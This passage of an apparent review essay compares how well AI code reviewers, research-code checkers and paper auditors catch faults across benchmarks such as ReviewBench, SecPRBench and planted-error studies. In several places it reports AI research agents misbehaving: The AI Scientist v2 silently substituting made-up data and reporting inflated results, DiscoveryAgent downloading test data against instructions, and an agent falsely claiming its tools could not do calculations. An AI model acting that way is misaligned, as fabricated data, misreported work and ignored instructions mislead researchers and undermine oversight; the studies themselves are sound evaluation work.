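But the harness reported an average of 8.4 possible faults per review, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5.5 alone, and its median cost was ten times as high. Each report that caught one of those six faults contained between 14 and 32 findings. The first finding in a report identified the known fault in at most 54.6% of cases, with or without the harness. A developer who read only the first finding would have gained little or nothing from the harness.

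Anthropic's harness is not necessarily better. SecPRBench rewards recall and can't count false alarms, and Codex Security may have avoided many of them by reporting less. The two harnesses also ran different models with different instructions and budgets.

### GitHub's ReviewBench

The lower figure, 26%, comes from a benchmark that covers code review in general. GitHub announced it on October 5, 2026, in Zhou and Carderera de Diego's *ReviewBench*. It contains 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, and its answer key combines faults from several sources. (LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, has a different benchmark with the same name, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

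On October 11, Foma (2026), an AI agent that writes a blog, queried the data behind GitHub's public ranking. The top entry among 28 was Copilot Code Review Balanced, a version of GitHub's own reviewer. It had found 26% of the confirmed issues with a precision of 87.8%, which means it raised about four false alarms for every 26 issues it found. These figures are second-hand and describe the ranking on a single day.

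Foma was responding to a team lead at Linear, a software company. The team lead had written in June that agents now did most of the bug-finding, so he or she had stopped reading changes line by line and spent the time checking whether a change solved the right problem. Foma accepts that this can be a sensible trade-off, but warns that a team copying it relies on a reviewer that misses three of every four known issues.

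The warning is fair, but it treats all issues as equally important. When GitHub later tested newer models on the same benchmark, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model set-up caught 61.3% of the critical bugs, according to Pogorelec. Many of the issues behind the 26% figure may therefore be minor ones that a team could tolerate. Still, missing almost 40% of critical bugs is a lot for a team that no longer reads the code itself.

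A key that combines several sources can also favor a reviewer that helped build it. Suppose a project has 100 faults. Two equally good reviewers, A and B, each find 40 of them, and human reviewers find 20, all independently. A key that combines A's findings with the human ones contains 52 faults: the 40 that A found and 12 that only the humans found. A's recall is then 40 out of 52, or 77%, while B's is only 40%, because B finds 40% of the faults in the key.

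Having experts check every entry doesn't remove this advantage, because the faults A found are all real and the key is still missing the ones that only B would have found. The more Copilot's own findings contributed to the key, the weaker its first place on ReviewBench is as evidence.

AACR-Bench has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues built it from 200 pull requests in 50 projects and ten programming languages. About three quarters of the issues in its answer key came from six models, which probably gives those models an advantage over other models.

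### Why 26% and 78% can both be right

The two figures measure different things. SecPRBench measures how often a reviewer finds one particular vulnerability, which was serious enough that someone reported and fixed it. A reviewer that finds it gets full marks for that change, even if it misses five smaller problems. On a benchmark that also lists those five, the same review would have a recall of one in six.

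The reviewers also had different instructions. Five of the SecPRBench models were told to report every plausible security failure, even without a way to exploit it. This encourages a reviewer to report findings it isn't sure about, which raises recall. Copilot has to keep developers from ignoring it, and its precision of 87.8% suggests that it leaves out many doubtful findings. Whether a reviewer includes doubtful findings can affect its scores more than which model it uses. On AACR-Bench, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had over four times the recall but much lower precision when it wasn't working as an agent.

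Recall can also be low because the reviewer and the people who made the answer key care about different things. In the benchmark that turns human review comments into tests, all the review agents together solved only around 40% of the tasks. The agents often commented on different aspects of the code than the human reviewers did. Some of what they missed was surely important, but the 40% figure doesn't distinguish overlooked faults from points that only a human on that project would have raised.

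Even for a single product, GitHub's Copilot, older and newer figures are hard to compare. In October, Balanced had a recall of 26% and a precision of 87.8% on ReviewBench. By December, GitHub estimated that Balanced caught 61% of issues in its tests and that 75% of its comments pointed to real problems, Pogorelec reports. GitHub had updated Balanced in the meantime, and the newer tests included live pull requests, for which nobody has a complete list of faults. Copilot may have started to report less certain findings, which would explain the higher recall and lower precision, but a change in how GitHub counted issues could produce the same pattern.

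As a rough guide, the best reviewers of late 2026 find 60% to 80% of the serious faults that people already know about, and a much smaller share of everything that could be wrong with a change. They probably have lower recall on faults that nobody has discovered, since some of those were missed because they are hard to see.

### Rankings from companies that sell reviewers

GitHub is one of several companies whose product does best on the company's own benchmark. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* collects examples. Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, reported that its product caught 82% of the bugs in a test on five projects, 24 percentage points more than the next best tool. When a competitor, Augment Code, ran its own test on the same five projects, Greptile caught 45%.

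DeepSource points out that Greptile's test had only 50 cases, so a few unusual ones could change the result. But chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. With 50 independent cases, a score of 82% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 69% to 90%, still far above 45%. The two companies probably set up the tools differently or used different definitions of a catch. Neither test shows which of the two numbers a customer should expect.

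Qodo tested its reviewer and seven others on 100 pull requests with 580 issues, and its own came first with an F1 of 60.1%. This test is much larger than Greptile's, but Qodo had a language model plant the faults. As Mahmud found with hardware designs, planted faults can be easier to catch than real ones. They may also suit some reviewers better than others, and Qodo was in a good position to know which kinds its own product handled well.

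The critics, DeepSource and Qodo, also sell code reviewers. Qodo's comparison of public benchmarks, *AI code review benchmarks*, warns that a test by its rival CodeRabbit is not a neutral product comparison. CodeRabbit uses that test, a set of 25 difficult pull requests, to check changes to its own models and instructions, which doesn't require neutrality.

A company's benchmark can favor its own product even if the company doesn't cheat. The company knows how to configure its own product but may run competitors with their default settings. It also chooses which faults count, and has little reason to publish a test that it loses. A benchmark also becomes less informative once a company uses it to improve its product. GitHub used ReviewBench in developing Copilot's current review settings, so some of those settings may work better on the 219 test changes than on other people's code. A buyer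 could avoid most of these problems by running several reviewers, with comparable settings, on old changes from its own projects that later turned out to contain bugs.

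## How many faults do they find in research code and data analyses?

In the security benchmark SecPRBench, reviewers found fewer logic errors than memory faults, probably because recognizing a logic error requires knowing what the code should do. Logic errors are even harder to recognize in research. If an online shop charges the wrong total for three books, some customer will notice, because the right total is easy to work out. But researchers usually write an analysis to find an answer nobody has yet, so there may be nothing to compare a wrong result with.

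In a well-known example, a spreadsheet formula behind Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on government debt and economic growth left five countries out of an average. The spreadsheet gave no error message, and the paper's results influenced austerity policies. Samsonau (2026) cites this case in *scicode-lint* and describes a smaller one from a published speech-synthesis program. The program lets the user set a random seed, a number that should make its random choices repeatable, but never uses the seed. Two runs with the same seed will therefore divide the data differently, without warning the user.

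AI generators make silent errors too. *PRBench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce physics papers from start to finish. In the most widespread failure, agents described the right equations but made subtle mistakes when turning them into code. The programs ran to the end and gave plausible output. A reviewer can learn little from running such a program without a trustworthy result to compare its output with.

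### Scaling the data before splitting it

When researchers train a predictive model, they set part of the data aside as a test set. The model's accuracy on the test set estimates how well it will do on new cases, but only if the test set did not influence training. Letting it influence training is a mistake called data leakage.

Many models work better if all variables have a similar range, so researchers often subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Here is a common way to get this wrong in Python:

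```
scaled = StandardScaler().fit_transform(data)
train, test = train_test_split(scaled)
```

The first line calculates the mean and standard deviation from all the data, including the rows that the second line sets aside for testing. The correct version splits first and calculates both from the training rows alone:

```
train, test = train_test_split(data)
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(train)
train, test = scaler.transform(train), scaler.transform(test)
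```

Suppose the training values are 2, 4 and 6 and the only test value is 20. The training mean is 4, but the mean of all four values is 8. If the code computes the mean before splitting the data, the training value 6 ends up below the mean when it should be above it. The test value ends up 12 above the mean instead of 16, so it looks less unusual than it should.

Both versions run and report a believable accuracy. To object, a reviewer must know that the order matters and work out which rows each calculation used, even when the two steps are in different files. It must also avoid objecting to valid code, such as code that scales data with fixed constants from an earlier study.

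The reviewer should also judge how much the mistake matters. With thousands of rows and a random split, the two means will be almost equal, and the mistake usually does little harm. But if a researcher uses all the data to pick the 20 genes, out of thousands, that best predict a disease, leakage can make pure noise look predictive. Human researchers often make such mistakes. Samsonau cites a survey that found leakage errors affecting 294 papers in 17 fields.

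### Looking for known mistakes

Samsonau's tool, scicode-lint, checks Python code for 66 specific mistakes, including this one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped prepare a question about each mistake, with examples of faulty and correct code. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a single workstation graphics card, then answers all 66 questions about the user's file. The expensive models do the difficult work only once, so repeating the checks costs little. This is static review, because the tool reads the code without running it.

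The tool was 97.7% accurate on the examples written for its own questions, but did worse on other code:

| Code | Who decided what was a bug | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short scripts with 148 planted bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 85% |
| Data-science notebooks, leakage during preparation of the data | Humans | 65% | 100% |
| Data-science notebooks, repeated use of the test set | Humans | 80% | 18% |
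| 38 published papers, used to improve the questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | Unknown |
| 35 published papers, not used for this | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | Unknown |

On the notebooks, the tool found all the leakage from data preparation but missed every overlap between training and test data. A reviewer's recall on data leakage may therefore depend mostly on which kinds of leakage the evaluation includes.

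The findings that the tool rated critical were the least reliable. In the first set of papers, only 5 of 21 were valid. Three rounds of improvement had reduced false alarms on these papers from 408 to 45, but valid findings also fell, from 116 to 85. Sonnet's verdicts are also an imperfect answer key, because Sonnet had checked the questions during development too and could have approved the same misunderstanding twice.

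A larger model would probably do better, but some of these checks may not need a language model. Samsonau notes that older programs that use fixed rules to trace how data moves through code have higher precision on the few kinds of leakage they cover. It seems sensible to use those programs where they exist and a model to check for the other mistakes.

### Setting a tester against the generator

A checklist can't cover mistakes specific to one study. In *AI-for-Science Low-Code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes tests for each new task and a second agent, the generator, writes programs to pass them. The testing agent first turns the scientist's request into a plan, which the scientist can correct. The generator then writes 20 programs per round. The system runs some of them and estimates the scores of others from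 their similarity to programs it has already run.

A program's score is the share of tests it passes, with some tests counting more than others. Every test starts with a weight of 1, which changes after each round:

new weight = 0.2 × old weight + 0.8 × (average score of programs that pass − average score of programs that fail)

If the programs that pass a test score an average of 0.9 and those that fail it average 0.4, the test's new weight is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.7, the weight drops to 0.04, because the test seems to fail the better programs. The scores also help determine which tests and sample programs go into the next round's instructions. The process stops when a program passes every test or, by default, after three rounds.

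This procedure can discard a faulty test if most of the other tests are sound. But it measures how well the tests and programs agree, so tests that repeat the generator's mistakes about the science will keep a high weight.

On SciCode, a set of research programming problems divided into steps, the system raised the share of steps that GPT-4o solved from 24.1% to 37.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 31.3% to 42.7% on steps and from 7.7% to 13.8% on complete problems. How much of this improvement came from the tests is unclear. Expert background knowledge alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on steps to 38.8%, and the system's planning stage also adds such knowledge. The system also makes many more attempts than the single model it is compared with. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5 on ordinary programming problems, updating the tests helped only from the third round on.

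A program that runs can still fail its task, and this happened often on ScienceAgentBench, which contains data-analysis tasks from several sciences. With GPT-4o, 90.2% of the system's programs ran properly but only 26.5% completed the task, so almost two thirds ran and still failed. Neither benchmark counts how many faults the tester found, so these results don't give its recall.

One of the programs that Zeng and colleagues publish as a showcase contains a severe data leak. The task was to predict the elevation of points on a beach from their distance along it and conditions such as wave height. The program scales its data correctly, using only the training rows, but then creates a new input in both the training and test data by multiplying the elevation by the wave height and dividing by the size of the sand grains. This input can't be calculated for a beach whose elevation is unknown.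 Since the model also receives the wave height and grain size, it can largely recover the elevation it is supposed to predict.

Zeng and colleagues present the added inputs as a strength because those inputs draw on theories of how beaches form. Testing whether the program runs and gives elevations in a sensible range would not expose the leak. A reviewer could catch it by checking whether each input would be available before the answer is known.

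Detailed feedback can help a generator a lot if the reviewer knows enough to give it. *RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 102 tasks that involved implementing methods from machine-learning papers and other computer-science research. GPT-5 solved 29.4% of the tasks when it received only the log and notice that its code had failed, and 71.6% with the most detailed feedback. However, the feedback came from a model that had the original researchers' code, which a reviewer of new research would not have, and the most detailed feedback included the correct lines. Most failures came from misreading the paper or lacking knowledge of the field, and a reviewer could easily have the same problems.

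### Paper alone, or paper with logs and code

Some errors are not visible in the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out machine-learning research by themselves, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, they randomly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong without telling the systems. A method tested on the supplied data should then score at most about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100%, which a reader who didn't know about the wrong labels might have taken for a good result. The system had replaced the supplied data with smaller samples or data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this.

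Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers are supposed to choose a model by its results on training and validation data and use the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49% of the time, but never did so when all the scores agreed. If a paper reports only the chosen result, a reviewer cannot see how many others the system tried.

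To measure how much the missing records matter, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects from the two systems. For each of four problems, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the problem. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of flawed projects the model flagged, and the number after the slash is the percentage of sound projects it flagged by mistake.

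| Problem | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67 / 52 | 87 / 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 / 56 | 83 / 22 |
| Misusing performance measures | 42 / 44 | 76 / 29 |
| Reporting only the best test results | 32 / 25 | 67 / 27 |
| All four | 47 / 44 | 78 / 30 |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged flawed and sound projects at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts were almost useless. For data leakage, it flagged sound projects more often than flawed ones. Access to the logs and code made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

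Even the better result includes many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given problem, an auditor with these overall rates would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound projects. The test also favored the auditor in some ways. The auditor's instructions named the problem and explained how to recognize it, and it would most likely find fewer problems without being told what to look for. Leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers planted those errors and, at least for leakage, edited the logs to match. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old and fairly small model, and a current one might do much better with the same files.

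Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. Many projects could not currently meet this requirement. *Beyond the Text* (2026) started with 188 repositories produced by automated research agents and found that 92 lacked the evidence needed for a reliable audit, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. An error rate calculated from the other 96 is weak evidence about the error rate in those 92.

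### Auditing a report against its records

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed to be easy to audit. The system saves the agents' conversations, results and code after every step, and separate audit agents can search these records. To test this, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and had Claude models corrupt 25 of them. Some corruptions changed a number or a sample size. Others exaggerated an effect, removed a stated limitation or described a check that never took place. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of claims.

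The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could read the records but not rerun the research. It labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. Its average F1 was 96.5%, roughly what an auditor would score by finding 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raising one false alarm.

With the report alone, its F1 was 26.8%. Flagging every claim would have scored 67%, as on Mahmud's hardware benchmark, so the low figure partly reflects the scoring. "Uncertain" counted as a miss, though it is often the right answer when an auditor has no evidence.

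The organization of the records also seemed to matter. The same auditor did less well on reports from two other systems, even with their files. One report gave the coverage of a measurement as 58.7% when it was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary cited a different file for the number. Another report omitted a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission, although the evidence was in the files, scattered across several experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the reports came from different research and had different corruptions, but DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

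The 96.5% measures whether an auditor can tell when a report contradicts its own records. Queen and colleagues say that it does not measure scientific correctness. For example, if the generator had scaled the data before splitting it and reported the resulting accuracy faithfully, every claim would have matched the records.

Audit agents can help with deeper errors when someone asks the right questions. One traced a set of stored predictions to a file of test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers went back to a checkpoint from before the download and reran the later work with stricter controls. Another audit showed that the system had grouped genes by the first letters of their names. It had treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family, although many are unrelated, and this undermined the conclusion of that round of research. The code would have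 run without errors, and a reviewer would need some knowledge of biology to see the mistake.

### Do audit agents help human experts?

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the audit agents help people find errors. They planted 36 errors in a paper generated from one of DiscoveryAgent's runs, after discarding those that would be easiest to spot. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find as many as they could. All eight had the paper and the code. Four also had the research records and an audit agent, while the other four could not use any AI tools.

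| Average per person | Without AI | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without AI found one planted error in total. The difference between the groups is large, but with four people in each, its size is very uncertain. The group with an AI assistant also had extra records, which may account for some of the difference. An ordinary coding agent might have helped just as much. No group had the audit agent working alone, so the experiment can't show whether the humans added anything.

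Even with the audit agent, people found fewer than 10% of the planted errors on average, far below the 96.5% in the other experiment. The tasks were very different, though. In the other experiment, the auditor received a numbered list of 50 claims and checked each one, while people in this one had to decide which parts of a long paper to question and had only an hour. A reviewer might do better by first listing every claim in a report and then checking each against the records, at least for errors of this kind.

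In the group with the audit agent, 42% of findings matched a planted error. This is a lower limit on precision, since some of the other 19 findings may also have been real errors.

### Rechecking published results

The experiments so far mostly used planted errors, while audits of published work deal with real ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a survey and experiment on AI-run research, describes a study in which an agent and humans audited the same 340 statistical claims. They agreed on 86%, and a third check of the other 48 or so found errors by both the agent and the humans. The agent's accuracy could therefore be higher than 86%. It could also be lower if the agent and the humans sometimes made the same mistake, because the third check covered only their disagreements.

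A reviewer can also repeat a calculation and compare its result with the published one. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 papers in computational physics. It came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims, and within 10% for 83.2%. It did best on the spacing of atoms in crystals, where 62 of 63 values were within 5%. These figures cover only calculations that fitted the agent's time budget.

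Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the agent raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Yet about 91% of the papers that could be scored reproduced at least qualitatively, so the results of most papers with concerns must have broadly held up. A calculation can be repeatable even if it rests on a poor assumption, because an agent that follows the paper's method faithfully will repeat its mistakes.

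A mismatch can also be the agent's fault. In early runs, the agent often said that its physics software could not do a calculation when it could. The researchers gave it two short files of advice and told it to consult them before giving up, which ended these false refusals in a test on 15 papers. Without that fix, someone might have blamed the papers for calculations that the agent never tried.

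*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) adds a step to determine who is responsible for each error. Agents reproduce social-science results from a description of the methods, and GPT-5.4 then compares their code with the original wherever the numbers differ. Another auditor checks each explanation for the difference and attributes the error either to the original researchers, if they left out data or described their code wrongly, or to the agents, if they extracted the methods badly or didn't follow them. This is useful because an author can do very little with only the knowledge that a number failed to reproduce.

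Some faults are much easier to detect than others. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which automated verifiers with access to execution logs caught nearly all planted execution failures, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. In another study, agents reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably caught problems with code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context.

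Authors can supply some of that missing context. At MLSys 2026, a machine-learning conference, an agent checked whether papers were reproducible, and authors repaired or explained the problems it reported. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) compared audits that used the authors' completed checklists with audits that used blank ones. The authors' answers affected which code the agent inspected or ran, and whether it asked for corrections. An author who is confidently wrong about the code could therefore lead the agent away from the error.

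## How many faults do they find in scientific papers?

A journal or conference referee usually sees only the finished paper, not the logs or code, and so has to look for statements that contradict each other, misreport a cited source or can't be true. Researchers have tested AI reviewers on this task by planting errors in real papers. The best reviewer in one study found about 25% of the errors, and the best in another found 81%.

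Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints for *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). In the table below, Litvak planted the omission, and the other three errors come from the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia's team used.

| Kind of error | Original | Planted version | Clue |
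|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | A 200-fold speedup cuts a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes | The same speedup cuts it from 13 hours to 6 minutes | 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes |
| Reversed conclusion | The abstract calls a method scalable | The abstract warns that its cost grows steeply | The body reports that the cost rises only mildly |
| Broken equation | γ² = 1/(1 − v²) | γ² = 1/√(1 − v²) | The first version is a standard formula |
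| Omission | A sentence explains how the study calculated its main measure | No explanation | Readers can't judge what the study measured |

A reviewer can catch the wrong duration with one division. Catching the reversed conclusion requires comparing the abstract with a passage many pages later. The equation comes from the theory of relativity. When v, the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, is 0.6, the correct version gives 1.56 and the broken one gives 1.25, but a reviewer who doesn't know the formula would have to derive it. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain, because nothing on the page is false.

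### From subtle to blatant

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all too recent to be in the models' training data. They made three faulty copies of each paper and kept one clean copy. Each faulty copy had a wrong citation, a wrong number, a mathematical error and a "general issue". The machine-learning papers had 180 errors in total, and the astrophysics papers had 177 because one had too few equations.

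Each kind of error has three levels: subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle number error changes 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A clear one changes −1.5 to −5.1, and a blatant one divides a whole into parts of 40% and 75%. For citations, a subtle error reports another paper's 14.3% as 16.5%, a clear one drops a condition that limited the cited result, and a blatant one turns an upper limit into a lower limit. In mathematics, a subtle error flips the sign of a minor term, and a blatant one adds quantities with incompatible units.

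Reviewers generally found more of the blatant errors, but an error's subtlety level doesn't always match how hard it is to find. Subtle general issues include typos such as "affect" for "effect", while clear ones include methods that don't fit the results. On the machine-learning papers, the more capable reviewers found 71% of the subtle general issues but 45% of the clear ones. The overall scores count a typo the same as a reversed conclusion, so they don't reliably show how many serious errors a reviewer catches.

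Some of the subtle errors are hardly errors. For example, one edit removes "Schechter-like" from the description of a model in a cited paper. The sentence becomes less informative but is still true, so a good reviewer might reasonably leave it alone.

### Why a procedure helps

Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three sets of instructions. The first was a free-form request, a single sentence asking for a referee report. The second, at 471 words, asked the model to check citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency, and gave a short example of each. The third was a full procedure of almost 6,000 words that explained how to carry out the checks. The researchers also ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could run programs and download papers.

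The table shows the percentage of planted errors found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it.

| Reviewer | One sentence | Short list of checks | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61 / 64 | 69 / 76 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 / 44 | 53 / 66 | 53 / 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 29 / 34 | 53 / 67 | 61 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 / 11 | 21 / 49 | 37 / 51 |

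A request for a referee report doesn't include an instruction to recalculate percentages, so a model can answer it with a summary and some general criticism. The records of Claude Code's work on the astrophysics papers show that, with the one-sentence request, it read each paper and replied without writing any programs, although it could have. With the full procedure, it typically took nine steps per paper and wrote 21 programs in all. Its recall rose from 42% to 91% on number errors and from 19% to 71% on mathematics errors, while the cost rose from about $0.33 to $1.73 per paper.

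Tool access alone did not help. With the one-sentence request, Opus 4.7 found fewer errors when run in Claude Code than in a single call without tools.

Most of the improvement came from telling the model what to check. In Claude Code, the short list accounted for 24 of the 32 points gained on astrophysics and 32 of the 39 gained on machine learning. But the list named the same kinds of error that the researchers had planted, so the gain could be much smaller for other faults. The full procedure also roughly halved the number of general objections, which were rarely wrong, so a reviewer that follows it may miss some problems it would otherwise have raised.

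GPT-5.5 gained the least from the procedure, probably because it already did many of the checks. With one sentence of instruction, it found 80% of the number errors in both fields.

With the short list, between 17% and 27% of the single models' objections to clean copies of the astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3% to 6% under the full procedure. The longer instructions therefore seem worthwhile for astrophysics, even for GPT-5.5, which found fewer errors with them. On the machine learning papers, the short list and the full procedure led to similar rates of false objections.

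Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that instructions also helped two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When told to compare the abstract with the results, and the text with the figures, they found 22.2%. That is a large relative gain, but the models still missed most of the errors, so better instructions didn't make up for their weakness.

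*Auditing AI peer reviewers* also tested its own system, Skepthical, which assigns each kind of check to separate agents. Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, and cost $2.41 per paper. GPT-5.5 with the short list came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields but raised more false alarms. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online service, found 41% in astrophysics, the only field where the paper tested it. Two small open models trained for paper review found less than 3% in each field.

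Language models also decided whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions, all from one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models gave credit where the researcher would not have, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

### Which errors are hardest to find?

These are the recall percentages by kind of error for three of the strongest systems, again with astrophysics first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Code used the full procedure.

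| Kind of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80 / 91 | 91 / 87 | 80 / 91 |
| Mathematics | 76 / 91 | 71 / 71 | 74 / 78 |
| General issues | 73 / 84 | 56 / 76 | 82 / 84 |
| Citations | 18 / 58 | 27 / 60 | 47 / 53 |

Citation errors are hard to catch because the evidence is usually in another paper. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical has to download them, which probably explains its lead in astrophysics. Most of the errors it still missed were in statements it had never selected for checking.

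In machine learning, Skepthical had no such lead. A reader who knew the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 machine-learning citation errors without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better. A reviewer working in a less familiar field should therefore be required to open the cited papers.

An error's position in the argument also affects how often reviewers find it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. For each paper, a model drew a graph linking the main claims to the supporting claims, evidence and methods. The further a contradiction was from a main claim in this graph, the less often reviewers found it.

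Missing an error far from a paper's main claim can still matter, although Teo and colleagues treat these errors as less serious. For example, a mistake in how the researchers divided their data can invalidate the whole result. Errors in the main claims may also be easier to catch because a paper repeats those claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so changing one copy leaves several others that contradict it. Some planted errors may have been easier to spot because of awkward wording. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

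In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims when it read the text alone. These errors are visible within one sentence, such as one that calls a difference significant and then gives p = 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Neither model found any reversed trends, which require checking the tables. For example, a paper might state that accuracy falls with depth when its tables show it rising.

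The models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they received the figures as well as the text. About half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received. The scores were also a poor guide to quality. With text alone, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 to clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances, while human reviewers had averaged 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8 respectively.

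### What a catch rate leaves out

Litvak tested eleven systems on the psychology papers between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the 100 errors, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Reviewer3, a commercial review tool, came last with 30. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, caught 57. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with about 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

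Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so he made a harder one, partly by deleting information. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the method required. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and some 440 of them matched no planted error. Those 440 could be real faults in the original papers, matters of taste or mistakes by the model, so its precision could be anywhere from about 14% to nearly 100%. At ten minutes per comment, an editor would need more than eight hours to check the comments on one paper, so the review's usefulness would depend on that precision.

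It is also unclear which system is best without knowing how many of the comments were false alarms. Reviewer3 made only 125 comments and caught one planted error for every four of them. GPT-5.5 caught one for every seven comments. With reasoning turned off, it made 704 comments and caught one for every eleven. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so some of GPT-5.5's lead may come from commenting more.

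Zubeldia and colleagues did estimate false alarms, using the clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable. For the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates leave out ambiguous objections, and the judges often disagreed about general issues. The researchers also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, which may have favored Skepthical.

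### Errors that stayed in the log

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reports much lower recall on errors of logic. The test used 115 papers, each in three versions with one error per version. One version overstated a finding, another changed a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, and the third changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the result. The reviewers wrote a normal conference review and received credit only if its list of weaknesses identified the error.

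ProReviewer, an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, found the most planted errors, at 27%. The next best system found 21% with a model about 50 times as large. ProReviewer reads the paper section by section, keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, and marks claims as supported, weak or invalid. For each weakness in its final review, it must refer to entries in the log. Human evaluators preferred its reviews to all the others on three of four measures of quality, so people can rate a review highly even when it misses most of the planted errors.

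The researchers then examined 50 missed errors of each kind. In about half of those with a changed result, the agent had not compared the altered number with the relevant table or figure. In other missed errors, cause and effect had been swapped ("B causes A" instead of "A causes B"), and either statement sounds plausible by itself.

For altered conclusions, 44% of the errors missing from the agent's review appeared in its log. In one case the agent marked a claim as weak in its log because the conclusion overstated the results, but in its review it mentioned only missing comparisons and limited experiments. Reporting all such errors would have raised the agent's recall on altered conclusions from 27% to about 59%.

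A conference review has room for only a few weaknesses, but a generator could work through a much longer list. Giving the generator the whole log would recover some of the errors that the review leaves out. It would also give the generator more mistaken entries, since 13% of the log entries that Fang and colleagues checked misrepresented the paper.

### Why recall ranges from 25% to 81%

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025), a benchmark, shows how much the choice of errors can affect the result. The researchers had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors that undermine the key claims of machine-learning papers. Each model discarded those of its own errors that it considered too easy, then searched for the rest in a fresh session and found roughly half of them. The researchers removed those as well, leaving 713 errors in the final benchmark.

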